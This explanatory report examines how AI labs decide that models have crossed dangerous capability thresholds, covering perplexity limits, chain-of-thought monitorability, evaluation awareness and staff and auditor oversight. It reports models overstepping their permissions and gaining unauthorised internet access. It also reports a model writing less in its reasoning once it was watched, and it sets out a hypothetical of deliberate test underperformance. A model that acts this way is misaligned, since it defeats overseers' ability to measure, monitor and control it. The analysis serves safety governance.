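| Automated AI research | OpenAI | "new challenges" for human control | When people's control has become doubtful |

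The word "significantly" makes a capability threshold hard to apply. Suppose 10 per cent of science graduates complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task with a search engine, and 20 per cent complete it with an AI model's help. The model has doubled the success rate, but four in five people still fail. Whether the help is significant depends on how many people would try the real task and how much damage each success could do, which the test does not measure. Testers also cannot run the experiment with the real task, so they have to infer the danger from the stand-in.

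Some of Anthropic's footnotes make the judgement more specific. For novel weapons, it has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide, and harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It suggests comparing the team's chances with those in a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. Using a fixed baseline like this would also reveal the series of small improvements that Amodei's waiting period could miss.

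The company admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe, and accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

A threshold also needs a specified response when a model reaches it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating for biological or cyber capabilities requires security controls, along with safeguards against misuse if the company releases the model. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating. By August 2026 it needed one, because it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the model as Astra and reports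 that the company was by then rewriting the framework.

### The share of AI research that is automated

A threshold is harder to define for automated research than for weapons, because the danger lies in the speed of the whole process. Under Anthropic's policy, one of two ways to cross the threshold is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count.

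The other is a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress that is at least plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. A lab moving at 1.8 times the normal rate would achieve a gain of about 52-fold.

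METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast is close enough to this threshold that a modest measurement error could determine whether it is met. Anthropic clarified the threshold's definition in April after readers pointed out that its language about doubling was unclear.

Someone also has to decide how long a doubling must last. In its September system card, Anthropic looked for a sustained one. A single impressive model could result from luck or a large order of chips. But if a lab waits for three generations of models to confirm the trend, the loop that the threshold was meant to catch will already have run three times. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this delay by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, though an expectation is even harder for an outsider to check.

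A simpler trigger would be AI's share of the work, such as the 26 per cent of research that AI led at Anthropic in August. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to the government how much of the research loop they have automated. These reports would let officials follow the trend, but they would be a poor basis for a hard limit because a share of the work counts all tasks equally.

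Suppose AI does 60 per cent of the work at one lab, all of it routine coding, and 10 per cent at another, including the search for better training algorithms. A 50 per cent trigger would apply only to the first lab, though the second might speed up far more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly criticises the usual focus on AI replacing researchers. He thinks the step change could come from research on pretraining algorithms alone. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

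### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, but it did not propose a unit for measuring that growth.

In its essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To cross the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

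OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Under the limit relative to people, M could therefore pass every safety test and still be too capable to build. Amodei's five principles set no such limit, since they let a lab continue as long as its safeguards keep up.

Most of the proposal's details are still missing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, and said the details would matter a lot. Somebody would also have to decide which perplexity score corresponds to which degree of superiority over people, because the limit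 compares AI with people, while perplexity compares a model's predictions with a text.

### What perplexity measures

Pachocki had made the case for the measure the week before, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers run it on text that it did not see in training and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that really came next. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

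perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), where *n* = *N*

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, which is the average loss that developers try to reduce in pretraining. The last two columns below convert OpenAI's figures, assuming natural logarithms.

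| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

Pachocki argues that these seemingly tiny differences have accompanied enormous changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He thinks perplexity will stay informative as ordinary tests go out of date, however much of the research AI takes over.

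He would like developers to agree on a first limit, set partly in terms of perplexity, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The agreement would name a concrete milestone for this. His reason for urgency is that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research could keep up with all of it. (He attributes most of OpenAI's own acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and computing investments, and only a smaller part to automation.)

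In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. He also reported that her colleague, who posts as Tenobrus, was less sure it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A lab that finds a better algorithm can improve its model while staying under a compute threshold, but the improvement will show up in the model's perplexity score.

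### Why the scores are hard to compare

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The most immediate is that labs use different test and training data. They also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when two models predict the text equally well.

Suppose two models both need 0.6 bits per byte to encode a text, so they predict it equally well. The first model's tokens average four bytes, and the second's average five. The first model needs 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 bits per token, so its perplexity is 2^2.4, or about 5.3. The second needs 0.6 × 5 = 3 bits per token, so its perplexity is 2³ = 8. The second model looks much worse only because its tokens are longer.

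The effect is large compared with the progress OpenAI reports. If a model scored 0.76 with four-byte tokens, an equally good one with five-byte tokens would score 0.95, close to GPT-3.5's 0.99. A lab could therefore appear to be years behind a shared limit when it had already reached it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte, which removes this distortion. Microsoft has also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a result of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two results can be compared directly because the companies use the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens.

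Most rivals would not have that option because the data is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Switching to bits per byte would not solve this, because a lab that trains heavily on similar code would score better than one that trains mostly on prose, even if the second lab's model were more capable in general. If labs agreed on a public test set, a developer could train on it to make its model look better. A developer trying to stay under a limit might instead leave similar material out of its training data to make its model look weaker. An independent party would probably have to keep the test data secret and run the tests.

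Even OpenAI's own curve is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz notes a concern that it might not correct for the company's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

### What perplexity leaves out

A more basic weakness is that perplexity measures only the pretrained model. Developers then train it further and teach it to reason at length before answering. Pachocki accepts that this later training greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

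According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning and other later training improved the models a great deal. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. This may be the best argument for OpenAI's decision to use the measure only alongside other tests.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The score also does not show in advance what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. It is also unclear how far better prediction caused the leap in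 mathematics because, as Mowshowitz points out, many things were improving at the same time.

His last concession concerns the floor. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near the floor, a small fall in the score could reflect a large advance. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues use shows why. For training compute *C*, it gives

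loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

where 1.7 is the estimated floor for the text behind their formula. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the gap above the floor, so the loss falls from about 1.84 at 10²⁵ operations to 1.80 at 10²⁶ and 1.77 at 10²⁷.

OpenAI's data will have a different floor. If the same exponent applies, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 160 times as much with a floor of 0.65. Negotiators who agreed on a limit of 0.70 would not know how much more effective compute it allowed.

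### Monitorability as the first test

OpenAI's proposal also needs a way to assess monitorability, which is how well people can follow and check what a model is doing and why. People currently monitor a model mainly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed a metric and a broad set of tests for monitorability, and warned that larger models or changes in training methods or data could reduce it. OpenAI compared frontier reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, and found most of them "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than watching only actions and final answers.

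By November 2026 the company was writing that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. In one worrying example, Astra wrote much less in its chain of thought after testers told it that somebody was reading it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which suggests that he doesn't expect the present method to last.

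Combining monitorability with perplexity makes some sense. OpenAI found that a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, which also made it easier to monitor, though it cost more to run. A perplexity limit would not stop labs from improving their models this way, but the improvements would at least leave a written record. The argument depends on that record being accurate, and a lab under pressure to pass could train M to write reasoning that looks clear but has little to do with how it reaches its decisions.

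### Models that recognise tests

Testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes good behaviour in a capability test hard to interpret, because the model may behave differently when it does not detect a test.

A model that recognises tests could also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a threshold applies to any model that can complete at least 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. M can complete 80 per cent, but it fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test, which happens half the time. Its measured score is 40 per cent, so it stays under the threshold. A low score shows only that a model did not do something in that test, so it is weaker evidence than a high score, which proves that the model can do it. The account of Astra describes its behaviour and does not show that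 it concealed any ability. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase further as perplexity falls.

### Tests that become too easy

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, also become saturated when the best models solve nearly all the problems. Their scores can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the relation between loss and results on a well-known knowledge test. As loss falls, scores change little at first, rise steeply and then level off, so the test is most informative in the steep middle of the curve.

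A small gain on a nearly saturated test can hide a large increase in danger, because an attack usually takes several steps. If a model completes each of five independent steps 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack 33 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes the whole attack 77 per cent of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of 15 points, while the chance of a successful attack had more than doubled.

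Testers can write harder and longer tasks, but this takes time, and a fast-moving lab may have trained its next model before they finish. Until then, a near-perfect score on the old test shows only that the tested model has at least the capability its hardest problems require. An assessor may be able to say only that they cannot rule out the danger, as OpenAI said about Astra in August.

Anthropic notes in its policy that by the time AI reaches the threshold for automated research, it might be doing much of the analysis that risk assessments depend on, and might also be good at deception. Anthropic therefore wants assessors to consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. A lab that used M to help write and grade its safety tests would have to show that M had not influenced the results.

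## How companies and their staff decide that a threshold has been crossed

The company that builds a frontier model currently also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a procedure for this, and in 2026 both had to apply their procedures to models they thought might be dangerous.

### OpenAI's procedure

Suppose OpenAI had built M. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff would first run automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that M might have reached a threshold. They would put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group could decide whether M had crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. The group has to weigh all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone do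 not determine its decision.

If M had crossed a threshold, staff would write a Safeguards Report on the ways M could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group would then recommend releasing M, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

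The advisers have little independent power. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms, chooses their chair and can decide without them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had not named the members in the framework. The board committee is more independent, at least on paper. Altman left it in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who came from CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. But the committee acts after management has decided, and it gets most of its information from management.

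It is also unclear how stable the testing staff have been. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The advisory group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

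OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a faster procedure for training runs. Automated monitors check a model's actions and reasoning. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI allows up to another 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an agent could carry on for about an hour. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers.

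This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### Anthropic's procedure

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's policy. Earlier versions of the policy left the final decision on thresholds to this officer and the chief executive. The company now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In each report, staff assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and give the reasons for continuing.

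The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve this report only if the decision to continue rests partly on marginal risk. (The Trust is a body of outsiders whom Anthropic has tried to insulate from any financial interest in the company.) Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose existing models create a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and M would raise it to 2.1 per cent, a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. If five companies each justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds only this much, the chance rises to 2.5 per cent.

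OpenAI has a similar clause, under which it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Both companies can therefore let a competitor's conduct affect how strict they are, so the coordination problem also arises within their safety policies.

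| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | System cards and Risk Reports |
| Internal oversight | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| When the board comes in | Its safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | It must approve reports that rely on marginal risk |
| What staff can see | A summary of results and the group's advice, on request | Unredacted Risk Reports, for staff with regular clearance |

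In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This makes review of the reports more independent, though the Trust still has to choose to use the power.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The decision took 25 days. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on a few days of tests and the opinions of experts.

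Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company takes precautions until it can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, because the company will act even if its assessors think there is a 30 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI published its firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system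 from an ordinary user's account.

One way for a model to meet the definition of Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI described results for a browser and an operating system, so it had to judge how far they would generalise. It chose the stricter reading, which meant more work and a slower release for its product. This makes the finding more credible, although a reputation for having the most powerful model also has commercial value.

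OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests designed to get around its training, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts are not really independent, but the safeguards still depend heavily on the further layers of detection OpenAI has behind the refusals.

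OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra did not itself stop development. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating means that OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller runs under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had been holding back. Four days later it rated Astra Critical and announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

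It makes sense to prepare safeguards as soon as a danger looks likely. But if the same company decides both when a model is dangerous and when its safeguards are good enough, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company added the safeguards early or was late to rate the model as dangerous.

### Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

In September 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Williams and Freund explain that reaching either threshold commits the company to at least its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on access and stronger security. Anthropic had been using these for some models since May 2025, so admitting that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 would have been a fairly small burden.

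In February, Anthropic had already described how weak the evidence on weapons can be. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models had appeared before it ended. In such cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway.

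That precaution works well for CB-1, where the safeguards already exist. It is harder to apply to CB-2, where the company has to judge whether a model can replace rare expertise that testers may be unable to measure safely. Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 wording on 26 May to better match the danger it had in mind. There is no evidence that the change altered the result for Opus 5.5, but to rule that out, an outsider would need to see the same evidence judged against both versions.

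### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside the company

On 28 September, the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it was holding the model back until the model met the company's safety standards.

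This was a judgement about the model's behaviour more than its abilities. Only four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its "most aligned model to date". In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

A perfect result like this is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that cheats 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent tests without cheating. Astra can also often tell when it is being tested. And the result is much weaker evidence about Astra's next version, which has had more training.

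OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters report, it wrote that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework.

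Claims circulated in November that staff considered some internal models unsafe to release. On 18 November, OpenAI confirmed in a post that it was holding back at least one model for safety reasons. This is consistent with the claims, but does not establish who objected or whether the leadership had wanted to release it.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February.

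The same revision removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding difficult to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold because it could not yet do all the work of a junior remote researcher. But it said that ruling out that ability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The revision also dropped Anthropic's promise to make a full case that it had reduced the risks from such a model to an acceptable level, and kept only the much higher threshold, for a model that doubles the pace of AI progress.

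Anthropic continued to report on the danger. It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and the new Risk Reports cover some of the same topics. But readers who had relied on the old threshold as an early warning no longer had one.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its attempts to persuade others to act. Second, policy in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth and away from safety rules. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

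Williams and Freund argue that if admitting M has crossed a threshold would force a company to pause while its rivals continue, its assessors have a reason to find that M has not crossed it. A policy with milder consequences might therefore produce more honest findings. They also point out that the old pledge would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

Even so, they think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny, and pausing to keep it would have sent governments a very strong signal. A Risk Report that admits the danger but justifies going ahead would produce neither the scrutiny nor the signal. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the same transparency. On balance, they came to favour the change because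 they prefer honest limits to promises that nobody expects a company to keep.

Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it is also a strong case against leaving companies to decide when to stop. By Anthropic's own reasoning, a pledge to stop unilaterally becomes hardest to keep when it matters most. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause. In his second pacing essay, Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely, and wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Responding to the essay, Mowshowitz asked how Amodei would find out that Anthropic could no longer build AI safely.

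The law limits this freedom only a little. Under SB 53, large developers in California have to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant change within 30 days, but they can still adopt a weaker one. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties. It published this document in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### How staff influence the decision

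The people who write the tests often have the most influence over a threshold. OpenAI's biological tests, for instance, follow five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and specialists chose the questions for each. If the specialists leave out a route to a weapon, a model can score low and still be dangerous. The advisory group approves the account of how each kind of harm could happen, but it mostly depends on what the specialists tell it.

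Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who disagree with a finding can object through internal channels, but these don't give them a vote. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy, and in February it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about how it applies its framework.

Resignation attracts more attention, but it leaves the company with one fewer critic. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. He moved to Anthropic, where he signed the July letter. The public learned something about OpenAI from his departure, but he no longer had a say in what its thresholds should be.

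Others move between companies and government. Christiano worked at OpenAI, later joined CAISI, and now sits on the board that can overrule OpenAI's management. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 before joining OpenAI. Because governments need people who understand the tests and companies benefit from people who understand officials, the same few people may advise both on whether a threshold has been crossed.

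### What the July signatories disagreed about

An open letter lets staff speak to the public without resigning. The July letter carried weight partly because many of its signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety, help make these decisions. But the personal comments on the *Pacing the Frontier* website show that the signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself.

John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, an AI company, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government became involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered a US-supported effort "existential" for the free world. In its company endorsement, OpenAI preferred that the US government lead the work, with other labs and the open-source community taking part.

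They also differed on what they were preparing for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required people to "coordinate to slow down the race", which goes well beyond Ball's view that a plan is needed even if no one ever uses it. Laura Weidinger of Google cared about whom the technology serves as well as its speed, and wanted assurances on governance, safety and the public interest. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI would change society.

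These are disagreements about policy, and knowing how to train a model gives no special authority to settle them. Signatories have expertise in how fast models are improving and how well the tests work. But everyone else should also have a say in how much risk the public should accept and whether companies or governments should have the power to slow development.

### Money and silence

The staff who know most about M usually own part of the company that sells it. Anthropic's last funding round valued it at $965 billion. An employee who owns 0.001 per cent of the company therefore holds $9.65 million, and a delay that cut the company's value by 10 per cent would cost them $965,000 on paper. A catastrophe would hurt them more, but it is uncertain, while the loss from a missed release is immediate. People can act against such an interest, and many signatories did, but the final decision should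 not depend on their willingness to do so.

Pressure can also come from a company's culture. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations.

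Companies have also used equity to keep people quiet. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after public outcry. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking to be protected if they warned the public about risks.

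Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company, under an agreement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

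SB 53 gives stronger protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers in California may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who reported informed.

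Suppose a researcher who tested a model thinks her company wrongly placed it below a weapons threshold. The act protects her if she believes the danger is serious enough and reports it to the attorney general, but not if she goes to a newspaper. It may not protect an engineer outside the safety teams at all, although general Californian law protects workers who report suspected violations of the law. The researcher's case is hardest to make if the model falls below the threshold only because the company rewrote the threshold. The company may then have broken no rule, and she would have to argue that the model itself is a catastrophic danger.

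Legal protection for whistleblowers varies by jurisdiction. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 that would protect staff nationwide who report AI security weaknesses or violations of law. These protections make outside oversight more effective because an agency that depends on a company's reports needs someone who can tell it when those reports are wrong.

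### The Asilomar precedent

Scientists have stopped their own research before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this might create dangerous microbes. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not already carry them.

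Researchers largely complied with the pause. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume research under precautions that became stricter as the danger of an experiment rose. Some experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, made these ideas binding guidelines for its grant recipients. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

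Both the July letter and Berg's appeal came from the people closest to the work, who raised the alarm and asked for rules. But Berg and his colleagues asked for an immediate pause in named experiments, which laboratories could recognise without measuring anything. They also had a funder that could enforce the rules by withdrawing money. No funder has that power over all frontier labs, which compete for customers and investors.

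The experts at Asilomar were also writing rules for themselves. Most participants were molecular biologists who wanted the research to continue, and they concentrated on laboratory accidents, leaving aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, even though a biotechnology industry was starting to form. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents with no stake in the research reviewed the evidence before the work resumed. Two years later, the federal government added more people from outside science to the NIH's advisory committee.

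## Outside evaluators and auditors, and whom they depend on

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the evidence behind their safety decisions. Amodei made this the first step of his September plan, because a promise to slow down means little to rivals who cannot check whether a company is keeping it. But the companies still choose the outsiders, and in at least one case pay them.

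### What an outsider can check

A lab may invite outside testers to try a finished model. With black-box access, testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers, while white-box access also lets them study its internal workings. In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time.

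An auditor compares what the lab did with a written standard, such as the lab's safety framework or a law. They might check whether the lab ran every test it had promised before releasing M, which they could do without using the model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, observes M during training and can ask staff about things nobody wrote down.

| | Test of a finished model | Compliance audit | Embedded evaluator |
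|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | The model, and sometimes its internals | Records, policies and staff | Training runs, internal documents and staff, over a longer period |
| Who pays | A government, donors or the company | Usually the company | Donors or the company, so far |
| Who may publish | Depends on the agreement | The auditor gives an opinion, and the company often keeps the details | The evaluator in the best case, subject to redactions |
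| What follows from a bad finding | The company decides whether to fix or delay the model | The company corrects its practice, and a regulator may step in if a law requires the audit | The public may hear of it, and the company decides what to change |

The categories overlap in practice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR read drafts of the report and internal documents and interviewed staff, which gave it more access than a tester would have. But it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve that problem by checking a developer's answers directly.

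### The promises of September

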